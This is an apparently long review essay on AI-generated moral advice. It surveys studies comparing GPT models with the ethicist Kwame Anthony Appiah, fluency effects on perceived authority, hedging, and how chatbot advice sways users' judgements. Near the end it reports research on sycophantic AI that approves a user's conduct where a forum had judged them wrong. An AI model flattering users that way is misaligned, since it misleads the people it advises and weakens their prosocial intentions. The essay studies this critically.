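Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) report two studies in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. In the first, 501 people rated explanations of moral judgements written by a GPT model or by members of the public. They rated the model's as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. In the second, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from his New York Times column, The Ethicist. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on almost every measure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The exception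 was nuance, on which the two did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with caution because the column's questions are so difficult. The questions have no agreed answers, so the ratings measure only what readers thought of the advice.

The other comparison first appeared in a preprint, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), and then in full in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026). According to the published version, the researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example and gave it very little other instruction, so that differences in style would not drive the ratings. They used 20 dilemmas, all published in the newspaper after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the model could not have learned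 Appiah's answers in training.

The judges were 17 experts (academics and clergy), 69 MBA students at the Wharton School and 100 people recruited online. Some rated individual pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, without knowing the source. GPT-4 averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah, with a margin of error from −0.26 to 0.48. Others compared the two pieces of advice side by side and chose GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. The online participants chose it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the students 51.3%, but only the online participants' preference was statistically significant.

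The two studies together don't show that GPT-4o beat Appiah on style. The AI advantage seems to shrink when a model writes more like him, but it may not have shrunk at all. The margin of error in the Wharton ratings is easily wide enough to include a slight lead for the model, and the model did lead slightly in the side-by-side choices. The studies also used different models, dilemmas and questions, and Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns in Dillion and colleagues' test. They also cite an earlier experiment by Howe and colleagues in which ChatGPT did similarly well against professional columnists without being given a sample of anyone's prose.

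A single example reply is a fairly weak way to match style. Meincke and colleagues concede that their participants judged the usefulness of the advice and its delivery together.

### Telling readers who wrote the advice

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 people to three conditions, with five of the same dilemmas each. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. The other two groups read both pieces of advice, one group with the sources labeled and the other without. They said which piece was more useful and rated each on the seven-point scale. The ratings below are calculated from the published regression.

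| What participants saw | Chose the AI | Rating of GPT-4's advice | Rating of Appiah's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% | | |
| Both answers, labelled | 46.8% | 4.90 | 5.18 |
| Both answers, unlabelled | 53.7% | 5.05 | 4.94 |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% seems to show people warming to AI advice once they have read some. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect the change of question, because someone can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still prefer to consult a person. Labelling the advice lowered the AI's result by about 7 percentage points, and this effect is much easier to interpret because both groups read identical texts.

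Appiah's label contributed more to that change, raising the average rating of his advice by 0.24 points, while GPT-4's label lowered its rating by 0.15. Participants may therefore have been deferring to an expert at least as much as avoiding a machine. Together, the labels moved the gap between the two by 0.39 points, while the ratings of the unlabelled texts differed by only 0.11. Readers can evidently rate two competent answers to the same dilemma so similarly that labels affect the ratings more than differences between the texts do.

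On four dilemmas, contrary to the general pattern, people who had read the labelled advice chose the AI less often than people who had read none. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these dilemmas were less emotional than most (one was about moving unattended beach gear), and that Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do while GPT-4 had been more abstract. This is some of the only evidence about register itself from these comparisons, and it suggests that vagueness can make readers less likely to choose a model. But the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and abstract advice also gives the reader less to act on, besides sounding less direct.

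Readers who aren't told whether a human or an AI wrote a piece of moral advice may guess. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Another 153 people read some of these answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with its yes-or-no judgement and with its justification. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the model was davinci-002 and 71% when it was davinci-003. Overall, they agreed less with answers they attributed to AI, whether or not an AI had written them.

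Garcia and colleagues describe this as an anti-AI bias, but people may instead decide that a machine wrote an answer because they dislike it. Random labels avoid this ambiguity, so the 7-point drop in the Wharton experiment is a better estimate of the effect of knowing the source.

Neither result implies that raters in preference training would favour one answer over another, because they usually know that models wrote both. A dislike of answers that sound like AI would affect their ratings more. Participants in Garcia and colleagues' study took length, a lack of typos and formal words such as "additionally" as signs of a machine, so raters who disliked those signs would push a model away from the institutional style.

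### Making a model's answers sound human

Garcia and colleagues also came close to testing wording alone. In their first two sets of answers, participants agreed more with human answers about everyday, non-moral choices, but more with the models about "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to make them shorter, add typos and imitate human examples. The 77 new people who saw these versions were worse at spotting the AI and no longer favoured its answers to personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues infer that the linguistic quality of a moral judgement probably affects how acceptable people find it.

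This evidence is weaker than it seems. Davinci-002's advantage on personal dilemmas had not been statistically significant before the rewriting, so there was little advantage for the rewriting to remove. The test that found a significant change compared all three sets of answers, including davinci-003's, which had the clearest advantage. Shortening an answer can also remove reasons from it. In the original answers, length, typos and use of the first person didn't predict whether people agreed.

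The models' success on personal dilemmas may have more to do with their verdicts. Half of the agreement score came from the yes-or-no judgement. Davinci-003 was less willing than the human writers to sacrifice one person for several in these dilemmas, and participants tended to reject justifications containing words like "save" and "deaths" and to accept those that mentioned murder. It may therefore have won agreement largely by rejecting such sacrifices more often. Garcia and colleagues suggest instead that people found the AI's answers better reasoned. Comparing how much people agreed with the justifications alone, among answers that gave the same verdict, would help to decide between these explanations.

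These models are also old. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reported results for both, and even GPT-4o is now several generations behind, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would do against Appiah. Readers' reactions to wording have probably changed less, although people who now read chatbot prose every day may recognise it sooner.

### Substance and style in coaching

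In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the substance and style of AI coaching separately. Each of the 31 participants talked to five coaching agents about matters such as sleep, fitness and habits, then ranked the agents overall and on particular qualities. All five agents used Gemini 1.5 Pro but differed in how much they questioned, advised and encouraged the user. Substance included understanding the user's goal and circumstances and making relevant recommendations, while style included tone, length, encouragement and empathy.

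The agent that users most often ranked in their top two overall (61%) also led on every measure of substance, averaging 66%, but scored 44% on style. A simpler agent led on style with 57% and came a close second overall. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that users' overall preferences follow substance more closely than style, and that users dislike encouragement from a coach that isn't otherwise much help.

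The difference is small, however. Across the five agents, the overall figures correlate at about 0.98 with the substance averages and 0.93 with the style averages. (This assumes that the agent ranked last on both also came last overall, but the paper contradicts itself on this.) A gap that size means little with only five agents, one of which did badly at nearly everything. In a separate analysis, the strongest predictors of satisfaction were whether the agent seemed realistic and engaging, which looks like style, and whether it handled feedback well, which looks like substance.

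People probably judge health coaching more on its substance than they do moral advice, because they can tell fairly quickly whether a coach has understood, for example, that they work nights. Someone who asks for advice about a promise can't easily check whether the answer has given the promise the right weight, so they may rely more on the answer's style.

Among users with at least moderate experience of chatbots, 29% gave first place to the agent that behaved most like an ordinary chatbot, making many suggestions from the start. None of the less experienced users did. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this difference to familiarity, which would fit the theory that raters favour what they already know, but with 31 users it could easily be chance.

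### Crossing reasons with wording

To divide the credit properly, researchers would have to vary the reasons and the wording independently. They could start with column dilemmas on which a current model and Appiah reach the same verdict, list the reasons each gives, and have the same team of writers put each list into both registers:

| | Appiah's register | Chatbot register |
|---|---|---|
| Appiah's reasons | A | B |
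| The model's reasons | C | D |

The usual blind comparison sets D against A, which mixes the effects of wording and content. Meincke and colleagues roughly compared C with A by asking GPT-4 to write more like Appiah. If they had also included GPT-4's ordinary answers, they could have estimated how much the model's usual style helped or hurt. Isley and colleagues varied the wording while holding the verdict fixed, but they did not also vary the quality of the reasons.

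If the letters stand for average ratings, the model's whole advantage splits into three parts:

D − A = (C − A) + (B − A) + (D − C − B + A).

The first bracket is the effect of the model's reasons, the second is the effect of its wording, and the third is the extra effect of combining the two. Suppose that D scores 0.3 points higher than A, C scores 0.1 higher and B scores 0.2 higher. Wording then accounts for two-thirds of the difference between D and A, and the combination adds nothing. If B and C both scored the same as A, the whole 0.3 would come from the combination. That could happen if numbered lists help only when an answer has enough separate reasons to list.

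A further step would measure how much people favor advice because they agree with its verdict. Participants would give their own verdict on each dilemma before reading any advice, and the researchers would add answers that argue for the opposite verdict in the same registers. Ethicists would first check that the reasons on both sides were about equally strong, using lists of the reasons without the surrounding prose. Suppose that people rate an answer one point higher when they already agree with it. If a model's verdicts match those of 65% of readers and Appiah's match those of 55%, agreement alone would raise the model's average rating by 0.1 points more than Appiah's.

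The design should also include some deliberately poor reasons. Tom might read, "Declining the ticket would perhaps be the more appropriate course, given the considerable noise levels at live events," or, "Go and help her. She can't get a wardrobe downstairs on her own." Both give the right verdict, but only the second gives a reason relevant to his promise. Raters who preferred the first would be rewarding its register despite its weaker reasoning.

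Hedges that express real doubt and phrases that grant permission are part of the content, so the writers would have to keep them the same in every version and vary only the tone, layout, formality and hedges used just for politeness. Independent readers could then list the reasons they find in each version, to check that rewriting hadn't added or lost any.

The experiment wouldn't need a huge sample. In the Wharton study's labelled condition, 211 people judging five dilemmas each were enough to estimate the gap between two sources to within about 0.13 points. Testing whether reasons and wording have an extra effect when combined would take more people, because that estimate depends on four averages.

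No published study appears to have run the full design. The closest is an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao, described in Dolan's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026). The experiment had 447 people in China chat about stress with either a warm chatbot or a formal, efficient one. They then read a dilemma with low or high stakes, and the chatbot either accepted harm to one person to prevent a greater harm or refused to cause any harm. Style by itself had little effect on how moral the chatbot seemed. People tended to trust the warm chatbot more when the stakes were low, but saw more moral agency and feeling in the formal one when lives were at risk, particularly if it accepted the trade-off.

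Zhang and Zhao set the chatbot's style mainly in the chat before its advice, and they measured trust and impressions of the chatbot's mind, not the quality of the advice. They varied the moral principle behind the answer but not how well the chatbot argued for it. Their result is still a reason to run the crossed experiment on both minor and serious dilemmas, since a style that suits a question about a concert ticket may put people off when someone is in danger.

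People's impressions of an adviser's different qualities tend to influence one another, so asking participants directly whether they liked the reasons or the wording would be easier but might not separate the two. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people for *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* and found that those who saw language models as more likeable and intelligent also saw them as more moral. This is only a correlation, but it means that a high score for "reasoning" could come from a pleasant manner.

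Comparing small and large models would be an easier test that doesn't rely on such questions. Kasat and colleagues found that even the smallest model they tested usually appealed to high moral principle, and that the richness of a model's moral vocabulary seemed to depend more on its assistant training than on its size. Researchers could take advice from a small and a large model with similar training, have ethicists score the reasons as bare lists, and then have other people rate the advice as originally written. If the large model's reasons were clearly better but readers rated the two models' advice about equally, the readers were probably responding to the wording.

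## Whether easily read prose gains moral authority

Readers can trust prose more than its reasons justify simply because it is easy to read. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in a text. The theory is that readers don't notice why a sentence is easy to read, and attribute the ease to the truth of the claim or the competence of its author, even when the real cause is a clean font or a familiar phrase.

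Text can be easy to read for many reasons. Legible type makes words easy to see, which is called perceptual fluency. Conceptual fluency, the ease of grasping a meaning, depends partly on how well a text fits its context and how often the language pairs the same ideas (reviewed in Schwarz et al., 2021). It also depends on the reader's knowledge, so a paragraph that a civil servant reads without effort may slow another reader down. On the usual account, which psychologists often take from a 2009 review by Alter and Oppenheimer, ease affects many kinds of judgement regardless of its cause. That assumption explains why so much of the research uses fonts and colours, and it must hold for the results to apply to chatbot prose.

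### Legible statements

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, asked 229 undergraduates whether 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Some appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which are easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue. Participants judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance, and the clearer ones more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. In a meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues found an effect of about 0.49 for repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process.

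Even the small effect may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on a later colour-contrast experiment. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation had worked, but they didn't judge them any truer. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

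Believing a statement can also make it feel easier to read. In *Truth feels easy*, which reports five experiments with 712 participants, people found statements they believed to be true easier to read than ones they believed to be false. When they didn't know whether the statements were true, they found the true ones no easier to read than the false ones. So if a survey found that users who call a chatbot's advice clear also call it right, the advice might seem clear to them because they agree with it.

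### Long words

Long words are closer to the complaint about AI advice than poor legibility is, because they are part of the prose itself. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that 86.4% of 110 Stanford undergraduates had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Five experiments then tested whether making a text harder to read has that effect. In the first, Oppenheimer took extracts from graduate admissions essays and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest thesaurus entry. The other four used, in turn, two translations of Descartes, a simplified sociology abstract, an awkward font, and an essay printed with low toner.

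| What made one version harder | Participants | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest synonyms | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Denser translation, credited to Descartes | 39 in both Descartes rows | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Denser translation, anonymous | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Original abstract, against a simplified one | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Awkward font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Low toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

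The first row shows readers' confidence in admitting the applicant, on a scale from −7 to 7. The other rows show how intelligent readers thought the author was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Readers rated the writer of the harder text lower in every experiment except the toner one.

Swapping in words from a thesaurus can make a decent sentence bad, which would explain the first result even if ease of reading had no effect. The result for the sociology abstract counters this objection fairly well, because there the mechanical substitutions made the text simpler and its author seemed more intelligent. The statistics are less convincing. Oppenheimer reports the effect of long words on admissions as significant, but the published test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The results for the Descartes translations and the awkward font reach that cut-off only in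 a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. Perceived difficulty reliably accounted for the effect of complex wording in only one of the three experiments where this was tested.

Still, the direction of the effect fits poorly with the view that official-sounding prose impresses readers because it is hard to read. If the results carry over to advice, an author who writes "honouring the original arrangement would perhaps be the more appropriate course" should seem a little less intelligent than one who writes "you should keep your promise". Oppenheimer limits the claim to needless complexity and allows that a long word may help when it is the most precise.

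### Wrongdoing in a clear font

*Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer* (Laham, Alter and Goodwin, 2009) tested the idea on moral judgements, which the studies of place names and admissions essays did not involve. Participants read six short stories about moral violations, such as a man punching another in a bar and a family eating its dead dog. Three were in an easy-to-read font and three in a hard one. The study focused on changes in ease, when a story was easier or harder to read than the ones before it. Participants rated violations that were unexpectedly easy to read as less wrong than those that were unexpectedly hard.

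The finding concerns the act described, so it doesn't imply that people obey a clearly printed moral instruction. The same effect might even weaken good advice. If a chatbot smoothly restates Tom's plan as "a late cancellation for health reasons", the lie could seem less serious just before the chatbot advises him against telling it.

But Nadarevic and Kroneisen (2020), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?*, did not reproduce the effect in any of five studies with 694 participants in total. The studies varied the background behind the text, the font and the spaces between words. How people felt about each story did strongly affect how wrong they thought it was.

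*Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility* (Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright, 2022) reports the opposite effect. In three experiments, people judged a company's misconduct less harshly when the description was hard to read. Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright argue that difficulty makes readers deliberate, which weakens their first emotional reaction. The effect appeared only among people who scored higher on moral relativism, and it did not appear for companies' good deeds.

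Spears, Fernández-Linsenbarth and colleagues (2018), in *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas*, gave 51 students dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to save a group in hiding. The students rated such sacrifices as more acceptable when the text was in pale grey italics (3.29 on a six-point scale) than when it was in a clear font (3.01). Only students who saw the pale text first contributed to this difference, since those who started with the clear text gave the same average rating in both fonts.

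Both of these studies rely on the idea that hard-to-read text makes people think more analytically, but the best-known evidence for that idea has failed to replicate. That evidence was an experiment in which people solved more trick mathematics problems when the font was hard to read. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the font had no effect on how many problems people solved.

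FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a catalogue of replication attempts, lists a successful replication of the claim that people prefer others whose names are easy to pronounce, and a failed replication of an experiment in which visual contrast polarised moral judgements. On moral questions, three research groups have reported effects that are inconsistent with one another. The largest direct replication attempt found no effect, so it would be rash to assume that legibility affects what people think is wrong.

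Repetition may have a different effect. Pillai et al. (2023) conclude that the more often we encounter a particular wrongdoing, "the more we may believe it—but the less we may care". If this also applied to stock phrases, a reader who had seen "a breach of trust" many times might find the description credible but feel little about it. This is speculation, because Pillai et al. studied repeated exposure to particular misdeeds, not to a style.

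### When ease stops counting

Oppenheimer's toner experiment shows why it matters whether readers know what makes a text hard to read. Streaks on the page made the essay hard to read, and they obviously had nothing to do with its author. Readers seem to have overcorrected for the streaks, rating the author a full point more intelligent than readers of the clean copy did. The experiment had only 27 participants, so the size of that reversal is uncertain.

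Users who know that a chatbot writes smoothly about everything could similarly discount its fluency, or even become suspicious of it. Oppenheimer cites unpublished work suggesting that people under time pressure need the cause of fluency to be more obvious before they discount it, while people motivated to think carefully need less prompting. By that reasoning, someone with a real dilemma should be less swayed by smooth prose than a contractor with 15 minutes to rate two answers.

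The effect also seems to depend on contrast. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that ease matters mainly when it differs from what a reader has come to expect. Newman et al. (2015) paired claims with related photographs, which make claims easier to process. The photographs made claims seem truer when the same people also judged claims without photographs, but not when each person saw only one kind.

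Ease of reading could affect raters more than users. A rater in preference training reads two answers side by side and can directly compare how easy they are to read. A user reads one answer, in much the same prose as the chatbot's other answers. Ease might therefore influence what a model learns to write but do little to persuade the people who later read it. However, most of Oppenheimer's participants read a single text and still reacted to its difficulty, though they may have been comparing it with what they expected of an admissions essay.

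### Familiar form and dense grammar

The longer of Tom's two answers is easy to read in some ways and hard in others. Its numbered list shows where each point begins, and the answer opens with phrases he has probably read many times, such as "it is completely understandable". But he has to work out who is being honest with whom in "the role of honesty in the maintenance of trust", which would be clear from "you'd be lying to her". Noun-heavy phrasing may therefore offset some of the ease that model prose gains from its layout and stock phrases.

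It is unclear how much dense prose weakens the authority of moral advice. In *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, Schmidt and Heck (2024) wrote simple and complex versions of trivia statements. In two experiments with high statistical power, people took longer over the complex versions but judged them true just as often. Repeated statements, however, seemed truer. If moral advice works like trivia, familiar stock phrases could make an answer more believable, while complex grammar would slow readers down without making them doubt it.

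This also casts doubt on the assumption that all kinds of ease are interchangeable. Grammar that slowed readers had no effect on their judgments of truth in Schmidt and Heck's experiments, though Oppenheimer's readers rated authors lower for using long words. But these are different outcomes, since a reader may decide that someone writes badly and still believe their claim that Osorno is in Chile.

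Density could also affect which reasons in an answer a reader takes seriously. *Easy does it* (Shah and Oppenheimer, 2007) reports three studies in which people gave more weight to information that was easy to process, even though it was no more reliable. In Tom's list, "your friend may have difficulty finding a replacement" is much plainer than the item about honesty. He might conclude that the main problem is practical, and that he can solve it by finding someone else to carry the boxes before he rings to say he's ill.

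Dense prose does not necessarily make an adviser seem unintelligent. In Aharoni and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 came across as more intelligent than the students despite its abstract nouns, though its other advantages may have outweighed the density.

### Sounding official and sounding impartial

If ease of reading were all that mattered, Tom's blunt answer, "You promised", would carry more authority than the long one, because it is easier to read. Any extra authority in the long answer probably comes from other sources, likely including that it sounds impartial and that it sounds like an official body.

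People take a letter from the tax office seriously even when they can barely follow it. An official style gets authority from the institutions that write that way, so it works more like an author's name than like a legible font. In Oppenheimer's experiment with the translations, Descartes's name raised the author's perceived intelligence by 1.6 to 1.8 points, about twice as much as the plainer translation did. Oppenheimer also suggests that readers judge complexity by what they expect of a genre. If they expect official documents to be dense, an answer that sounds official may lose little by being hard to read.

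A plain, informal answer can be impartial. "You'd miss a concert and she'd be stuck with a flat full of furniture, and being stuck is worse" weighs both people's interests in everyday words. "Cancellation is impermissible" sounds official but includes no such comparison. An answer can also sound impartial just because it mentions both sides, whether or not it gives either proper weight.

Readers may find a chatbot impartial partly because they know it is a machine. Liew and colleagues describe a philosophical tradition that imagines artificial moral advisers as emotionally detached and free of personal prejudice. A reader who shares that view may find a chatbot fair however it writes. Participants couldn't make that inference when Aharoni and colleagues hid the source, and they saw no reliable difference in bias between GPT-4 and the students.

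### Seeing a chatbot as a moral agent

Liew and colleagues provide recent evidence on how impressions of a model relate to its moral standing, but very little on the effect of its prose. Their participants, almost all students and mostly in Malaysia, read descriptions of dilemmas about topics such as relationships, religion and abortion, imagined asking a chatbot for guidance, and rated chatbots on several scales. More than half had already used a chatbot for personal advice, but the survey gave them no advice to read.

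The researchers distinguished perceived agency, the impression that a system acts on its own intentions, from perceived morality, the impression that it can tell right from wrong. With the other ratings held constant, an agency rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a morality rating 0.28 standard deviations higher. The corresponding figures were 0.21 for likeability and 0.20 for intelligence. All three effects are small by the usual conventions. How human or lively a system seemed was linked to perceived morality only through perceived agency.

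These links suggest that the institutional manner could have opposing effects. Impersonal prose might make a model seem less like an agent, which would go with lower moral standing, but also more intelligent, which would go with higher standing. Liew and colleagues did not vary the prose, so their survey can't show which effect is stronger.

The researchers warn that fluent answers may lead users to overestimate a model's grasp of moral questions, but their data provide little evidence on this. One question asked whether chatbots "communicate smoothly and elegantly", but it was meant to measure how human they seem, and the researchers dropped it because it fitted poorly with the other questions on that scale. They propose markers of uncertainty as one remedy. These would add to the hedging that critics of the register already object to, though here the aim would be to make the model's advice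 less authoritative.

### Changing the ease and nothing else

None of these studies varied only how easy AI moral advice is to read. Garcia and colleagues added typos to a model's answers, which presumably made them harder to read, but they also shortened the answers. Rewriting Tom's advice in plainer grammar would have a similar problem, because "you should keep your promise" is easier to read than the original but also sounds less official.

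Repetition can avoid this problem because it makes a sentence easier to process without changing its wording. Participants would first do what looks like a separate proofreading task. Half would get a task that includes sentences that later appear in a chatbot's advice, such as "A promise matters more when someone is relying on it". The others would proofread unrelated sentences of the same length. Everyone would then read the same advice in the same layout, so an official tone or an air of fairness couldn't explain any difference in its authority.

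The advice should sometimes be bad, so one version would tell Tom to keep his promise and another, in equally smooth prose, would tell him to say he is ill. Participants would give their own verdict before and after reading, then rate how right the advice was and how competent the adviser seemed. Reading times would show whether the repetition had made the text easier to read. Another group would hear beforehand that some sentences might feel familiar from the proofreading, to test whether knowing the cause removes the effect.

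An experiment with about 65 people per version would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the usual one for repetition. For an effect as small as Reber and Schwarz's, it would need about 930, whereas Oppenheimer's font experiment had about 25. If familiar sentences made both the good and the bad advice seem more right, the advice would be gaining moral authority from being easy to read rather than from its reasons. If they only made the adviser seem more competent, the result would be more like Oppenheimer's, and Tom might admire the chatbot's prose without changing his mind about the concert.

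## What the register does to users' own deliberation

Ratings of an answer don't show how it affects the thinking of the person who asked for it. Tom might admire the chatbot's reply and still ring his friend to say he's ill, or he might remember only its conclusion that he ought to go and carry boxes.

Researchers can't observe deliberation directly, but they can measure parts of it. They can count the options Tom considers, such as finding a substitute or carrying boxes in the morning, and the reasons he weighs for each. They can also time him, record whether his verdict changes and how confident he is, and ask how responsible he feels for the decision. Each measure is ambiguous by itself. A new verdict may mean that he reconsidered or only that he deferred to the AI, and extra time may only mean that the AI's answer took longer to read. Experiments on AI advice have mostly recorded verdicts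 and confidence, and rarely the options people considered.

### Advice with and without reasons

Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed US residents one of these answers and asked them to judge a runaway trolley case. In the "switch" version, someone can divert the trolley from five people to one. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it only by pushing a stranger onto the track.

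In both versions, people found the sacrifice more acceptable when the advice favoured it, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT rather than "a moral advisor" made almost no difference. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice. Many of them must have been wrong, because their judgements still depended heavily on which advice they had read.

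The size of the effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 participants, because they excluded anyone who couldn't afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. People who had ignored the advice were presumably more likely to fail that check.

The follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), tested whether the reasons given with the advice affected people's judgments. In May 2023 the researchers gave 1,269 people the bridge dilemma with either a full ChatGPT answer or only the recommendation from that answer.

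| Source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved of pushing when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no reasons | 78% | 19% |

If reasons made the advice more influential, the gap between the two columns should have been wider when the answer included them. It was narrower, at 43 points with reasons and 54 without for ChatGPT, and 57 with and 59 without for the moral adviser. After allowing for sampling error, the reasons could have added at most about 3 points on average.

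Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with reasons than without (3.95 against 3.29, on a scale from 0 to 6), but followed it no more often. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful dilemma and then justify taking it. As evidence, they point out that those who followed the advice found identical text more plausible when it came from ChatGPT, a source they considered less authoritative. Participants may also just have expected less of a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised.

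The result implies that a clear recommendation can account for most of an answer's influence on users, however good or bad the prose around it. Whether Tom reads "the role of honesty in the maintenance of trust" or "you'd be lying to her" may matter less than whether the advice is to go. But the researchers deliberately chose transcripts that contained one sentence of clear advice. They didn't test a hedged recommendation or a list of considerations with no recommendation, where register would be most likely to matter. People also have little to check the reasons against in a trolley problem, whereas Tom knows his friend and could tell whether she really has nobody else to help.

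Those participants had not committed to a verdict before they read the advice, but AI advice can apparently also change a verdict people have already reached. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants reversed their judgements in 32% of cases for the switch dilemma and 37% for the bridge dilemma after reading an AI's argument for the other side.

Reasons may have more influence on which adviser people consult. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and showed them three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. The first bot recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour, for reasons the person shared. The second recommended the same option for reasons based on a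 competing value. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option. Participants most often wanted to ask the third bot (40% of choices), about 8 percentage points more than the first.

This could mean that people like an adviser who shares their concerns but makes them think again. However, Park and colleagues inferred people's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do, so the "opposite" recommendation may sometimes have been the one they already preferred. The experiment also didn't record whether anyone changed their verdict.

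### Hedges and checking

Hedges could protect users' deliberation by discouraging them from relying on an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could use other sources. In two of the AI groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw personal hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

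| | Plain answers | Personal hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

Personal hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges, which are closer to the institutional manner, had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. They may still work, though. Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, people agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a larger drop than in the group that saw personal hedges (79.5% to 73.4%).

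The hedges also led people to put in some extra effort. People spent 2.23 minutes on questions with an impersonal hedge and 1.84 minutes on those without. Personal hedges led people to report doing their own internet search for 34% of answers, up from 23%. This is some of the best evidence that hedged prose can make people investigate further.

The gain in accuracy depended on the AI being wrong half the time. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so correct answers had them as often as wrong ones. If the AI had nearly always been right, the same drop in agreement with it would probably have made people less accurate.

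Tom also can't look up the answer to a moral question the way he can look up a medical fact. A hedge might lead him to ask a sensible friend, or it might give him an excuse to do what he already wanted. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with moral questions.

Mild hedges may do little to reduce people's reliance on advice. In the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on only 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but on 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% that began "It's most likely". If moral advice works similarly, people will usually still rely on a recommendation that begins with "probably".

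To be helpful, a hedge should also carry information. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) estimated how confident 13 models were when they used particular hedges. It measured confidence by how often a model's other answers to the same question contradicted the hedged claim. A given hedge matched a fairly steady level of confidence within one type of task, but less so across tasks. The models ranked their expressions fairly consistently from less to more confident, but for most models this was largely because they were more confident when they didn't hedge. A user who slows down at "perhaps" but not at "probably" may therefore be responding to a difference that means little.

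### Verdict and tone in personal conflicts

In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, the AI's verdict on a personal conflict affected participants far more than its tone did (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*).

The 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports an experiment in which 804 people imagined themselves as the poster in a Reddit dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. To separate verdict from tone, the researchers kept GPT-4o's approving reply and had the model write a disapproving one in the same style, using the human commenter's arguments. They then had it reword both replies in the tone of a close friend.

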